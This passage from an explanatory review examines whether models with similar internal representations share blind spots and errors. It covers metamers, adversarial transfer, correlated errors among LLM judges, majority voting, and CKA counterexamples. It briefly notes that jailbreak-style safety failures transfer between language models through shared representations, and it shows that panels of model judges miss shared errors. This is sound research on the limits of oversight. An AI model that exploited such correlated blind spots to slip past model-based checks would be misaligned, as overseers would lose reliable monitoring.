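So these models share much more than the matching studies suggest. However, the training rewarded agreement, because each model's features had to rebuild the other models' activations as well as its own. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. Their dictionary leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a feature that matters only for a rare kind of input adds very little to the total variance.

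Two models can share a dictionary feature and still respond to partly different inputs. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) mapped the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 into a common space and trained one dictionary of 32,768 features there. For 590 candidate features, it compared the lists of inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.569. For two lists of equal length, that means about 73% of the inputs on one list are also on the other. The candidates are less than 2% of the dictionary, so the typical feature may overlap more or less.

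### From shared features to shared blind spots

All these studies count features that both models detect. The count leaves out features that both models lack, but a blind spot is often a difference that neither model detects.

Suppose two classifiers tell dogs from wolves, and both detect fur, pointed ears and bushy tails. Neither detects eye colour, which in this example is the only thing that separates huskies from wolves. All their features match, and both confuse huskies with wolves. If one of them also detected eye colour, the share of matched features would fall slightly, but the two would no longer share the blind spot. In a dictionary of thousands of features, one more detector would not visibly change that share.

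A perfect match would be more informative. If two models had the same complete list of features, with the same values on every input, then any two inputs represented identically in one model would also be represented identically in the other, and no readout from either model could separate them. The measured shares of matching features are far below 100%, and nobody has a complete list of features for a large model.

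Models can also fail together when they rely too much on a feature they share, as with the red hats. To find shared blind spots, researchers need to test both which differences models ignore and which features they rely on too heavily.

### Do models ignore the same differences?

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded the activations A that a photograph produces at one layer. Then they took an image of random noise, with activations A′, and changed its pixels step by step to reduce the mismatch

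‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

They kept the resulting image only if it matched the photograph far better than random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the model assigned both images the same class. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they also respond to the two images in nearly the same way. The metamer therefore shows which changes barely affect the model's responses, without researchers having to guess them in advance.

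People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last layers of ten standard vision models, and many of those images looked like noise. Feather and colleagues then tested each model's metamers on the other models. The other models misclassified most of the late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. If they had ignored the same differences as the ResNet50, they would have classified its metamers the same way as the original photographs.

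A ResNet50 trained to classify photographs was also one of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons*. The same type of network can thus share recognisable features with other models and still miss differences that they detect, which Feather and colleagues call "idiosyncratic invariances". This combination is the most direct evidence that shared features need not bring shared blind spots.

Some of these invariances depend on training. Adversarial training teaches a model to correctly classify images altered to mislead it. Metamers from models trained this way were more recognisable to other models and to people, so the training seems to remove some of the invariances specific to one model. Even so, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that classifiers trained this way can make different predictions even when their representations are similar.

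The changes that several models all ignore may be mostly harmless. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made metamers for several networks at once by switching between them every few steps. With suitable settings, even metamers for late layers could look natural and recognisable, while those for single networks stayed unrecognisable. A change that all the networks ignore is more likely to be one that a classifier should ignore, such as a slightly different background. The models could still share blind spots, because an image can look natural and lack a detail that matters.

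The result also depends on the search method. Very many images can match a photograph's activations, and Feather and colleagues caution that their method may not sample them evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search instead and found images further from the original photograph. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. Some of a network's invariances are therefore shared, and starting the search from noise may make the unshared ones look more dominant than they are.

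Deployed models also rarely encounter optimised noise. Feather and colleagues note that networks can behave similarly on natural images but differently on images unlike those they were trained on. So two classifiers might fail to recognise each other's metamers and still mislabel the same photographs.

### Adversarial images and fragile features

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a model misclassifies it. Many of these images transfer, meaning that they also mislead models that weren't used to make them. Transfer is a clear case of shared failure. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute it to shared features.

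They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Features that are useful but not robust are predictive and fragile. A classifier trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid them.

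To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and paired each class with a different one by a fixed rule. If the rule paired dogs with cats, they altered each dog picture slightly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", then filed it under "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained on it got 43.7% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning what a person can see in the training pictures would have led the classifier to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the fragile features. When they chose the wrong classes at random instead, the score was 63.3%, though robust features may have helped a little in that version.

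This suggests that adversarial images transfer because separately trained classifiers learn many of the same fragile features from the data. A change that reverses one of these features misleads every classifier that relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the altered pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often misled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. However, the test covered only five architectures, and some designs may just be more sensitive to small patterns of any kind.

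In this case, shared features do lead to shared failure, but only when something breaks the pattern's link with the class. On ordinary photographs, the pattern helps both models. Both detect it, so this shared failure is not a blind spot in the sense of something they both miss.

Not all adversarial images exploit features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues mention an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately made adversarial images that do not transfer between models. A new classifier trained on these images could not learn the classes, which fits the idea that adversarial images transfer only when they use features of the data.

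If shared features explain transfer, representational similarity might predict it. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured CKA between many pairs of image classifiers. The scores averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32, for VGG11 and DenseNet201, to 0.57, for two small networks designed for mobile devices. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, was more than 90% accurate at predicting how often some kinds of attack would transfer.

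That accuracy figure does not show that more similar networks are more often misled together, because a decision tree can exploit irregular patterns. The results also varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel call for further research before generalising from them.

Other measures seem more promising as predictors of transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that transfer correlates strongly with gradient similarity, which is high if the same small changes to the pixels increase the error of both models. It also correlates strongly with the smoothness of the model used to make the adversarial images, meaning how gradually its output changes with the input. Both were clearly better predictors than the model's accuracy. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that transfer closely followed the similarity between the adversarial changes that work on each model, while similarity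 of architecture was not a reliable predictor. Gradients and adversarial changes depend on the whole path from pixels to answer, including the readout, while CKA depends only on the representations. Gradients and adversarial changes are also more directly related to the failure, so it is less surprising that they predict it.

For language models, Angell and colleagues (June 2025) link the transfer of safety failures to shared representations.

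### Does a matched feature have the same effect in each model?

Two models can detect the same features but use them differently, so one can fail where the other doesn't. Suppose two classifiers are shown a picture of a husky in the snow. Both detect the snow, which counts towards "wolf", and the short snout, which counts towards "dog". Model A's readout gives snow a weight of 2 and the snout a weight of 1, so it wrongly answers "wolf". Model B's readout has these weights reversed, so it correctly answers "dog".

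Studies that match features across models rarely test what those features do. Dravid and colleagues ran one such test on Pythia-160M. Setting the activations of its 2,672 shared neurons to zero worsened the model's text prediction much more than doing the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers. The shared neurons are therefore important to Pythia, but the experiment does not show that they do the same job in GPT-2.

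A more direct test is to move activations from one model to another and see whether the output changes accordingly. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, did this with whole representations, not single features. He trained a small network to translate one language model's middle-layer representations into another's. For each of 20 new questions, he checked whether the translated representation was closest to the second model's own representation of the same question. It was 45–50% of the time for each pair of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, compared with 5% by chance.

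He then inserted the translated representation of a question into the middle of the second model while it responded to a prompt that contained only "Answer:". If the two models use such representations in the same way, the second model's response should relate to the question. As a control, he inserted the representation of a different question. The table shows how often the response was closest to the correct question out of the 20, in 30 trials for each pair.

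| From → to | Translation finds the right question | Output fits, right question inserted | Output fits, other question inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The translation worked about equally well for all three pairs, but it affected the output in only one. Even for that pair, the text was usually on a related subject but did not answer the question. For example, after he inserted "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

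The single positive result is seven trials out of 30, which is barely statistically significant. Both failures involve Mistral, but they do not prove that Mistral uses its representations differently. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests he may have chosen an unsuitable layer, or that compressing the model to fit his hardware may have interfered.

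## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Most studies find that models fail together much more often than they would by chance. How much more depends on what a study counts as the same mistake and how it defines chance. Counting mistakes requires only a model's answers, so these studies cover many more models, including closed models from the leading companies, than studies of representations do.

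### Removing chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. It starts from c_obs, the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, this share should be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

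κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the models match as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs. If two models with 90% accuracy match on 91% of inputs, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image classifiers and found that their mistakes overlapped more consistently than people's did, and that people mostly did not share the classifiers' mistakes. The highest consistency score, 0.793, was for two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and one with 121. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people averaged 0.331, while a person paired with a ResNet-50 scored 0.068.

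Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to take this into account. The formula is the same as for κ, but both terms change. Suppose model 1 gives an option o the probability p₁(o) and model 2 gives it p₂(o). The observed agreement on that question is

Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options

This is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance level for questions with m options is

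c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (m − 1)

where q is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The last term assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting.

The hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions shows the difference. P and Q never fail on the same question. R and S fail on exactly the questions that P fails, but R gives different wrong answers from P, while S gives the same ones. The CAPA values in the table are for models that put all their probability on the answer they give.

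| Pair | Error consistency | CAPA | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | −0.25 | −0.15 | never both wrong |
| P and R | 1 | 0.42 | 0% |
| P and S | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Comparing probabilities instead of only top answers matters when models are unsure. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ even though the models are almost identical. If one model gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, their top answers match even though the second model is nearly guessing. CAPA's observed agreement is almost the same in both cases, at 0.50 in the first and 0.51 in the second.

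Kim and colleagues use the measure in the last column of the table. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure that also takes this into account. It is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This share equals how often both are wrong when at least one is, multiplied by how often their answers match when both are wrong.

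The rate at which wrong answers should match by chance is harder to estimate. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match one time in three, but test writers often include one especially tempting option, which makes matches more likely. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes misclassification agreement, which bases the chance level on how often each model gives each label when both are wrong. That works for labels such as "dog" and "cat", but option B means something different in every multiple-choice question. Tieman and Markou tested 38 language models. For each pair, they estimate how tempting each wrong option is from the answers of the other 36.

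Their correction shows whether two models are more alike than models in general, but it also removes mistakes that nearly all models share. Anyone who wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's errors should leave those mistakes in, because if both models pick the same tempting wrong answer, the second won't catch the error.

### How error rates and correlation combine

The rate at which two models are both wrong depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Let E₁ be 1 when model 1 is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for model 2. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

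covariance = joint error rate − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits the rate at which two claim-checking models are wrong together into two terms. If the models have error rates of 10% and 5%, their joint error rate is about 0.005 + 0.065ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

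| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 100% |

The joint error rate cannot exceed 5%, because the better model is wrong only that often. The correlation therefore cannot exceed 0.69 for these error rates. With both accuracies fixed, the joint error rate is ten times higher at this maximum than it would be if the errors were independent.

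The identity also shows that a checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's is not necessarily better, since it may make more errors overall. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims from five datasets. They mostly compared probes, which are simple classifiers that judge from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

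A probe also reads a model's internal representations differently than the model does when it answers. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers to judge claims, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both models, and the error correlation was 0.25. Probes were more accurate, and the share accepted by both fell to 9.1%, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28.

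They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

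### Shared errors on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to each question. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected if models pick wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
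| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance levels differ because most HuggingFace questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Wrong answers matched more often than chance for every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared characteristics such as company.

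Some of these pairs are nearly the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related. A match that close suggests a common origin, so models from different companies may not have been trained separately.

Goel and colleagues examined more directly how similarity changes with accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they used CAPA to compare each model only with models from other developers, so that no model was compared with its own descendants. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from 14 fields, and on a set of reasoning tasks. CAPA's chance level already accounts for accuracy,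 so the rise isn't just due to better models agreeing on right answers. But the chance level also assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If stronger models mostly fail on questions where one wrong option is much more likely to be chosen than the others, some of the rise could come from that assumption.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever they matched the judge's own. Goel and colleagues had models judge whether written answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the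 questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models with errors similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

### Panels of recent models

The leaderboard models date from early 2025 or before. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much newer ones: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model read 400 pairs of responses and chose the better one in each pair. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

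The factor of 7.7 can be misleading because the same correlation produces a larger multiple when errors are rare. For two models with error rates of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the identity gives a joint error rate of about 4.8%. For error rates of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, it gives about 16%. The stronger models are wrong together less often, but when one errs, another is more likely to make the same error (about 60% of the time, compared with 47%).

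Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Suppose two models each actually get 5% of yes-no questions wrong, independently, and the key is wrong on 3% of them. Both models will usually be marked wrong where the key is wrong, so their measured error correlation will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels to test the effect of mislabelled items, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this for the weaker judges, whose own errors outnumber the flipped labels. The same number of bad labels would affect the correlation much more for models that are right 92% of the time.

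*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied how such correlations affect a vote. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

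Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Independent judges would produce the same variance if there were

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of them. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. As k grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges with the same correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

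The nine models' vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A simulation predicted about 94% for the vote if the models had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29, more than half of the 51. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46.

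Many of these items are ambiguous, so the majority of annotators may not be right in any strong sense. Kohli therefore repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of responses from a benchmark for judges. The vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 95.5%. The error correlation was 0.44.

The number of effective votes describes the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. In their data, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Combining six frontier models with five small ones gave 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. But the vote of those three was right more often (93.3% compared with 91.5%) because the small models make many more mistakes. The number of effective votes also depends on the kind of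 error measured. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found about two effective votes among 32 models when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they compared the distribution of the models' answers over the options with that of human answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people.

Voting failed similarly on factual questions in a benchmark of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

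The vote lost partly because it gave every model equal weight, and the weakest scored only 0.577. It still beat the models' average score of 0.746. Only four of the 15 models beat the vote, and a user could not have been sure which four without an answer key. The 87% is hard to interpret because Manrique and colleagues do not give a chance level. Some of the shared failures were due to the questions themselves. Of the ten hardest questions for the models, two depended on a document that the models had not received, one concerned a ruling from after their training, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

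### When every model fails

A router is a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. If a router or a vote can only choose among the models' answers, it must fail whenever all the models do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On a set of 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 of the models tested failed on five (7.9%).

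Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. Here are two invented trios of models, A, B and C, each answering four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first trio | Wrong in the second trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

In both trios, each model is wrong on half of the questions. Each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected if their errors were independent, so all pairwise correlations are zero. But the three models in the first trio are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on one question in four.

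The difference also appears in Chen's data, where a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. The prediction was exact for two AI models, but the gap grew as Chen added more. A study that reports only pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate how often all the models in a large panel fail together.

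The 17 failures are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model also solved only 83.6% of the problems, which is low for frontier models on this benchmark. A program graded the answers by matching them to a reference, so an incorrect reference or an answer in an unexpected format could make all 67 models look wrong. For the programming problems, Chen ran the models' code on test cases, which avoids the formatting problem, but there were only five failures.

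### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Multiple-choice questions make it unlikely that every model fails, because a model can pick the right option by chance. Twenty models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong only 0.3% of the time. Chen tested the effect of the format with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the written answers. On ten of these questions (12.7%), every model was now wrong, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

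The options also limit how a model can be wrong. Two models that would have written different wrong answers may both choose the same tempting option. Matching rates such as 60% or 87% may therefore be higher than they would be for written answers, while the rate at which all models fail is probably lower.

Counting matching mistakes in written answers is hard because two models can express the same misconception in different words or reach the same wrong conclusion by different routes, so Goel and colleagues restricted their similarity measure to multiple-choice questions. But people more typically use these models for written answers, which can be much less accurate. In the Colombian benchmark, no model scored above 0.451 for the correctness of its written answers, though this score is not on the same scale as multiple-choice accuracy.

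Forecasts also avoid fixed options, because a model can give any probability. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 without the 154 questions where this seemed likely. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

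This correlation is less striking than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, so the errors of any two forecasters tend to move together. Suppose two forecasters choose random numbers between 0 and 1, independently of each other and of the events, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

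(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

A correlation of 0.77 does not by itself establish that the models share mistakes, because the chance level for random numbers is 0.75. That is not the right chance level for the models, which did better than random numbers, so comparing them with the human forecasters on the same questions would be more informative. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of shared error.

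None of these studies covers the longer tasks that models now do as agents, such as writing and testing software over many steps. Tieman and Markou point out that when models pass messages or code to each other, one model's output becomes another's input, so biases they share could build up.

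## Must models that represent alike also err alike?

The error counts do not show whether models fail together because they represent inputs alike. Small mathematical examples show that even very similar representations do not guarantee shared errors. Two models can have a CKA similarity of 0.99 and never fail on the same input, while two models with very different representations can give identical answers. Stricter conditions do guarantee shared errors, but the usual similarity scores do not test whether those conditions hold.

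### One function, many representations

As Kornblith and colleagues pointed out, a network's answers stay the same if the next layer's weights undo a change to the representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in the simplest network that has an internal representation:

h = W₁x, then ŷ = W₂h

Here x is the input, h is the hidden representation and ŷ is the output. There is no nonlinear step, so the weights affect the output only through their product W₂W₁, and many pairs of weights have the same product. Braun and colleagues derived equations for every pair that reaches the lowest possible training error. In one example, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. One solution arranges the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still gets every item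 right, but the distances between representations do not reflect the hierarchy.

They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 training images until the table of activations looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. The original and altered networks therefore make the same errors on the training set, even though their representations are very different.

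Models with the same representation can also compute different functions. If we keep W₁ and replace W₂, the hidden representations stay the same but the answers can change. For example, reversing the sign of W₂ turns every yes into a no. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich studied a less extreme case, in which classifiers had similar representations but made different predictions.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two networks each take two inputs, either 0 or 1, and compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. In network 1, one hidden neuron is active if both inputs are 1 (AND), the other is active if at least one is 1 (OR), and the readout subtracts AND from OR. In network 2, one hidden neuron is active only for the input (1, 0), the other only for (0, 1), and the readout adds them.

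| Input | Network 1 (AND, OR) | Network 2 | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

Network 1 represents the two middle inputs identically and places the first and last furthest apart. Network 2 does the reverse. If we measure the distance between two inputs by counting the neurons whose values differ, the correlation between the networks' tables of distances is −1. Their linear CKA is 0.2. If a test counted "yes" as the right answer for 1, 1, both networks would get only that input wrong, so they would share all their errors.

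Large networks are unlikely to differ this starkly. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide hidden layer will contain some neurons of both kinds. Even so, in their experiments, networks trained on an XOR feature were less alike than networks trained on a feature that a single layer can extract.

### A score of 0.99 with no shared errors

Two neurons are also enough to show the opposite case, in which two models have matching representations but different errors. Suppose the models answer 100 yes-no questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them. In both models, the first neuron is +3 for long questions and −3 for short ones. The readout uses only the second neuron, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each model gets 10 questions wrong, five where the right answer is yes and five where it is no, and the models have no errors in common. Question length is unrelated to the right answers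 and to the errors.

Every column of activations then has a mean of zero, so we can compute CKA directly. The first neurons agree everywhere, and their average product is 3 × 3 = 9. The second neurons agree on 80 questions and disagree on 20, so their average product is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. This gives

CKA = (9² + 0.6²) / (9² + 1²) = 81.36/82 = 0.992

The error correlation is −0.11, the lowest possible value for two models with 90% accuracy. The table shows what happens if the models share some of their errors. In the last column, the first neuron is ±1 instead of ±3.

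| Questions both get wrong | Error correlation | CKA | CKA with equal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 0.992 | 0.68 |
| 1 (as expected by chance) | 0 | 0.993 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CKA rises with the number of shared errors, but by less than 0.01 across the full possible range of error correlation. Between real models, differences in irrelevant features would easily hide a change that small. CKA is far more informative when the neuron that decides the answer accounts for half of the variance instead of a tenth.

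In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain linear CKA as an average over random tasks. A task here is a list of target values, one for each input. For each model, they find the linear readout that best produces those values, with a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products. Linear CKA is the average of this sum, rescaled so that a perfect match scores 1.

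Most random tasks are ones nobody would set. In our example, the two readouts agree perfectly when the task is to report the length of a question, but their outputs have a correlation of only 0.6 when the task is to answer it. CKA is close to 1 because the length neuron has larger values, so tasks that depend on it produce larger outputs and dominate the average. Someone who cares about a particular task can compare the readouts for that task alone, which Harvey and colleagues think may be fruitful. They also show that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations implies a small difference between the readouts, but that difference is also an average over tasks.

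Hermann and Lampinen found that one feature can dominate similarity scores in trained networks too. They trained networks to report both an easy feature and a hard one. The resulting representations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone, as measured by both RSA and CKA. In a separate experiment with pictures, the average RSA score was 0.624 between two networks trained to classify shapes and 0.619 between two untrained networks.

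### When closeness does guarantee the same answer

Suppose two models have the same linear readout, which gives class i the score wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Their representations of an input are h_A and h_B, and model A answers with class i. Its margin is the distance from h_A to the nearest point at which another class would draw level:

margin = min over j ≠ i of [(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h_A + bᵢ − bⱼ] / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

If h_B is closer to h_A than this margin, model B must give the same answer as model A, right or wrong. For example, if "dog" and "cat" are the only classes, "dog" beats "cat" by 0.6 points, and the two classes' weights are a distance of 3 apart, the margin is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If h_B is closer to h_A than the margin for every input, the models share every error.

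This condition is much stricter than a high similarity score because it applies to each input separately, while CKA and Procrustes distance summarise the whole set. In the example with 100 questions, the two models' representations are identical on 80 and differ by 2 on the other 20, where the margin is 1. The average squared difference is 0.8, just 8% of the total variance, but all of it falls on the questions where the models disagree.

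The condition also requires both models to have the same readout. Separately trained models have different readouts, and rotating model B's representations to fit model A's helps only if the same rotation also makes their readouts match. If the representations come from a middle layer, the later layers can magnify a small difference between them. If each of the 22 layers after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B doubled a difference, it would grow about four million times. That is a worst case, but it shows why similar representations in the middle of a network guarantee little about the outputs unless we also know how sensitive the later layers are.

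A model may also be less sure of its mistakes than of its correct answers, which would make its margins smaller on those mistakes. Even a small difference in representation could then make a second model avoid them.

### When both models merge two inputs

Models can also fail together because both their representations lack the same distinction. Suppose each of two classifiers gives a husky and a wolf the same representation. Each classifier must then give both animals the same answer, whatever its readout, so it is wrong about at least one. The two classifiers may still err on different animals, since one may call both dogs while the other calls both wolves. But if each classifier gives three inputs the same representation, and those inputs need three different answers, each gets at least two wrong. Both must therefore get at least one of the same inputs wrong.

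In a language model, two prompts can have the same representation at the last token of a middle layer and still get different answers, because later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens. The argument works only if the two prompts have the same representation in everything the later layers can use.

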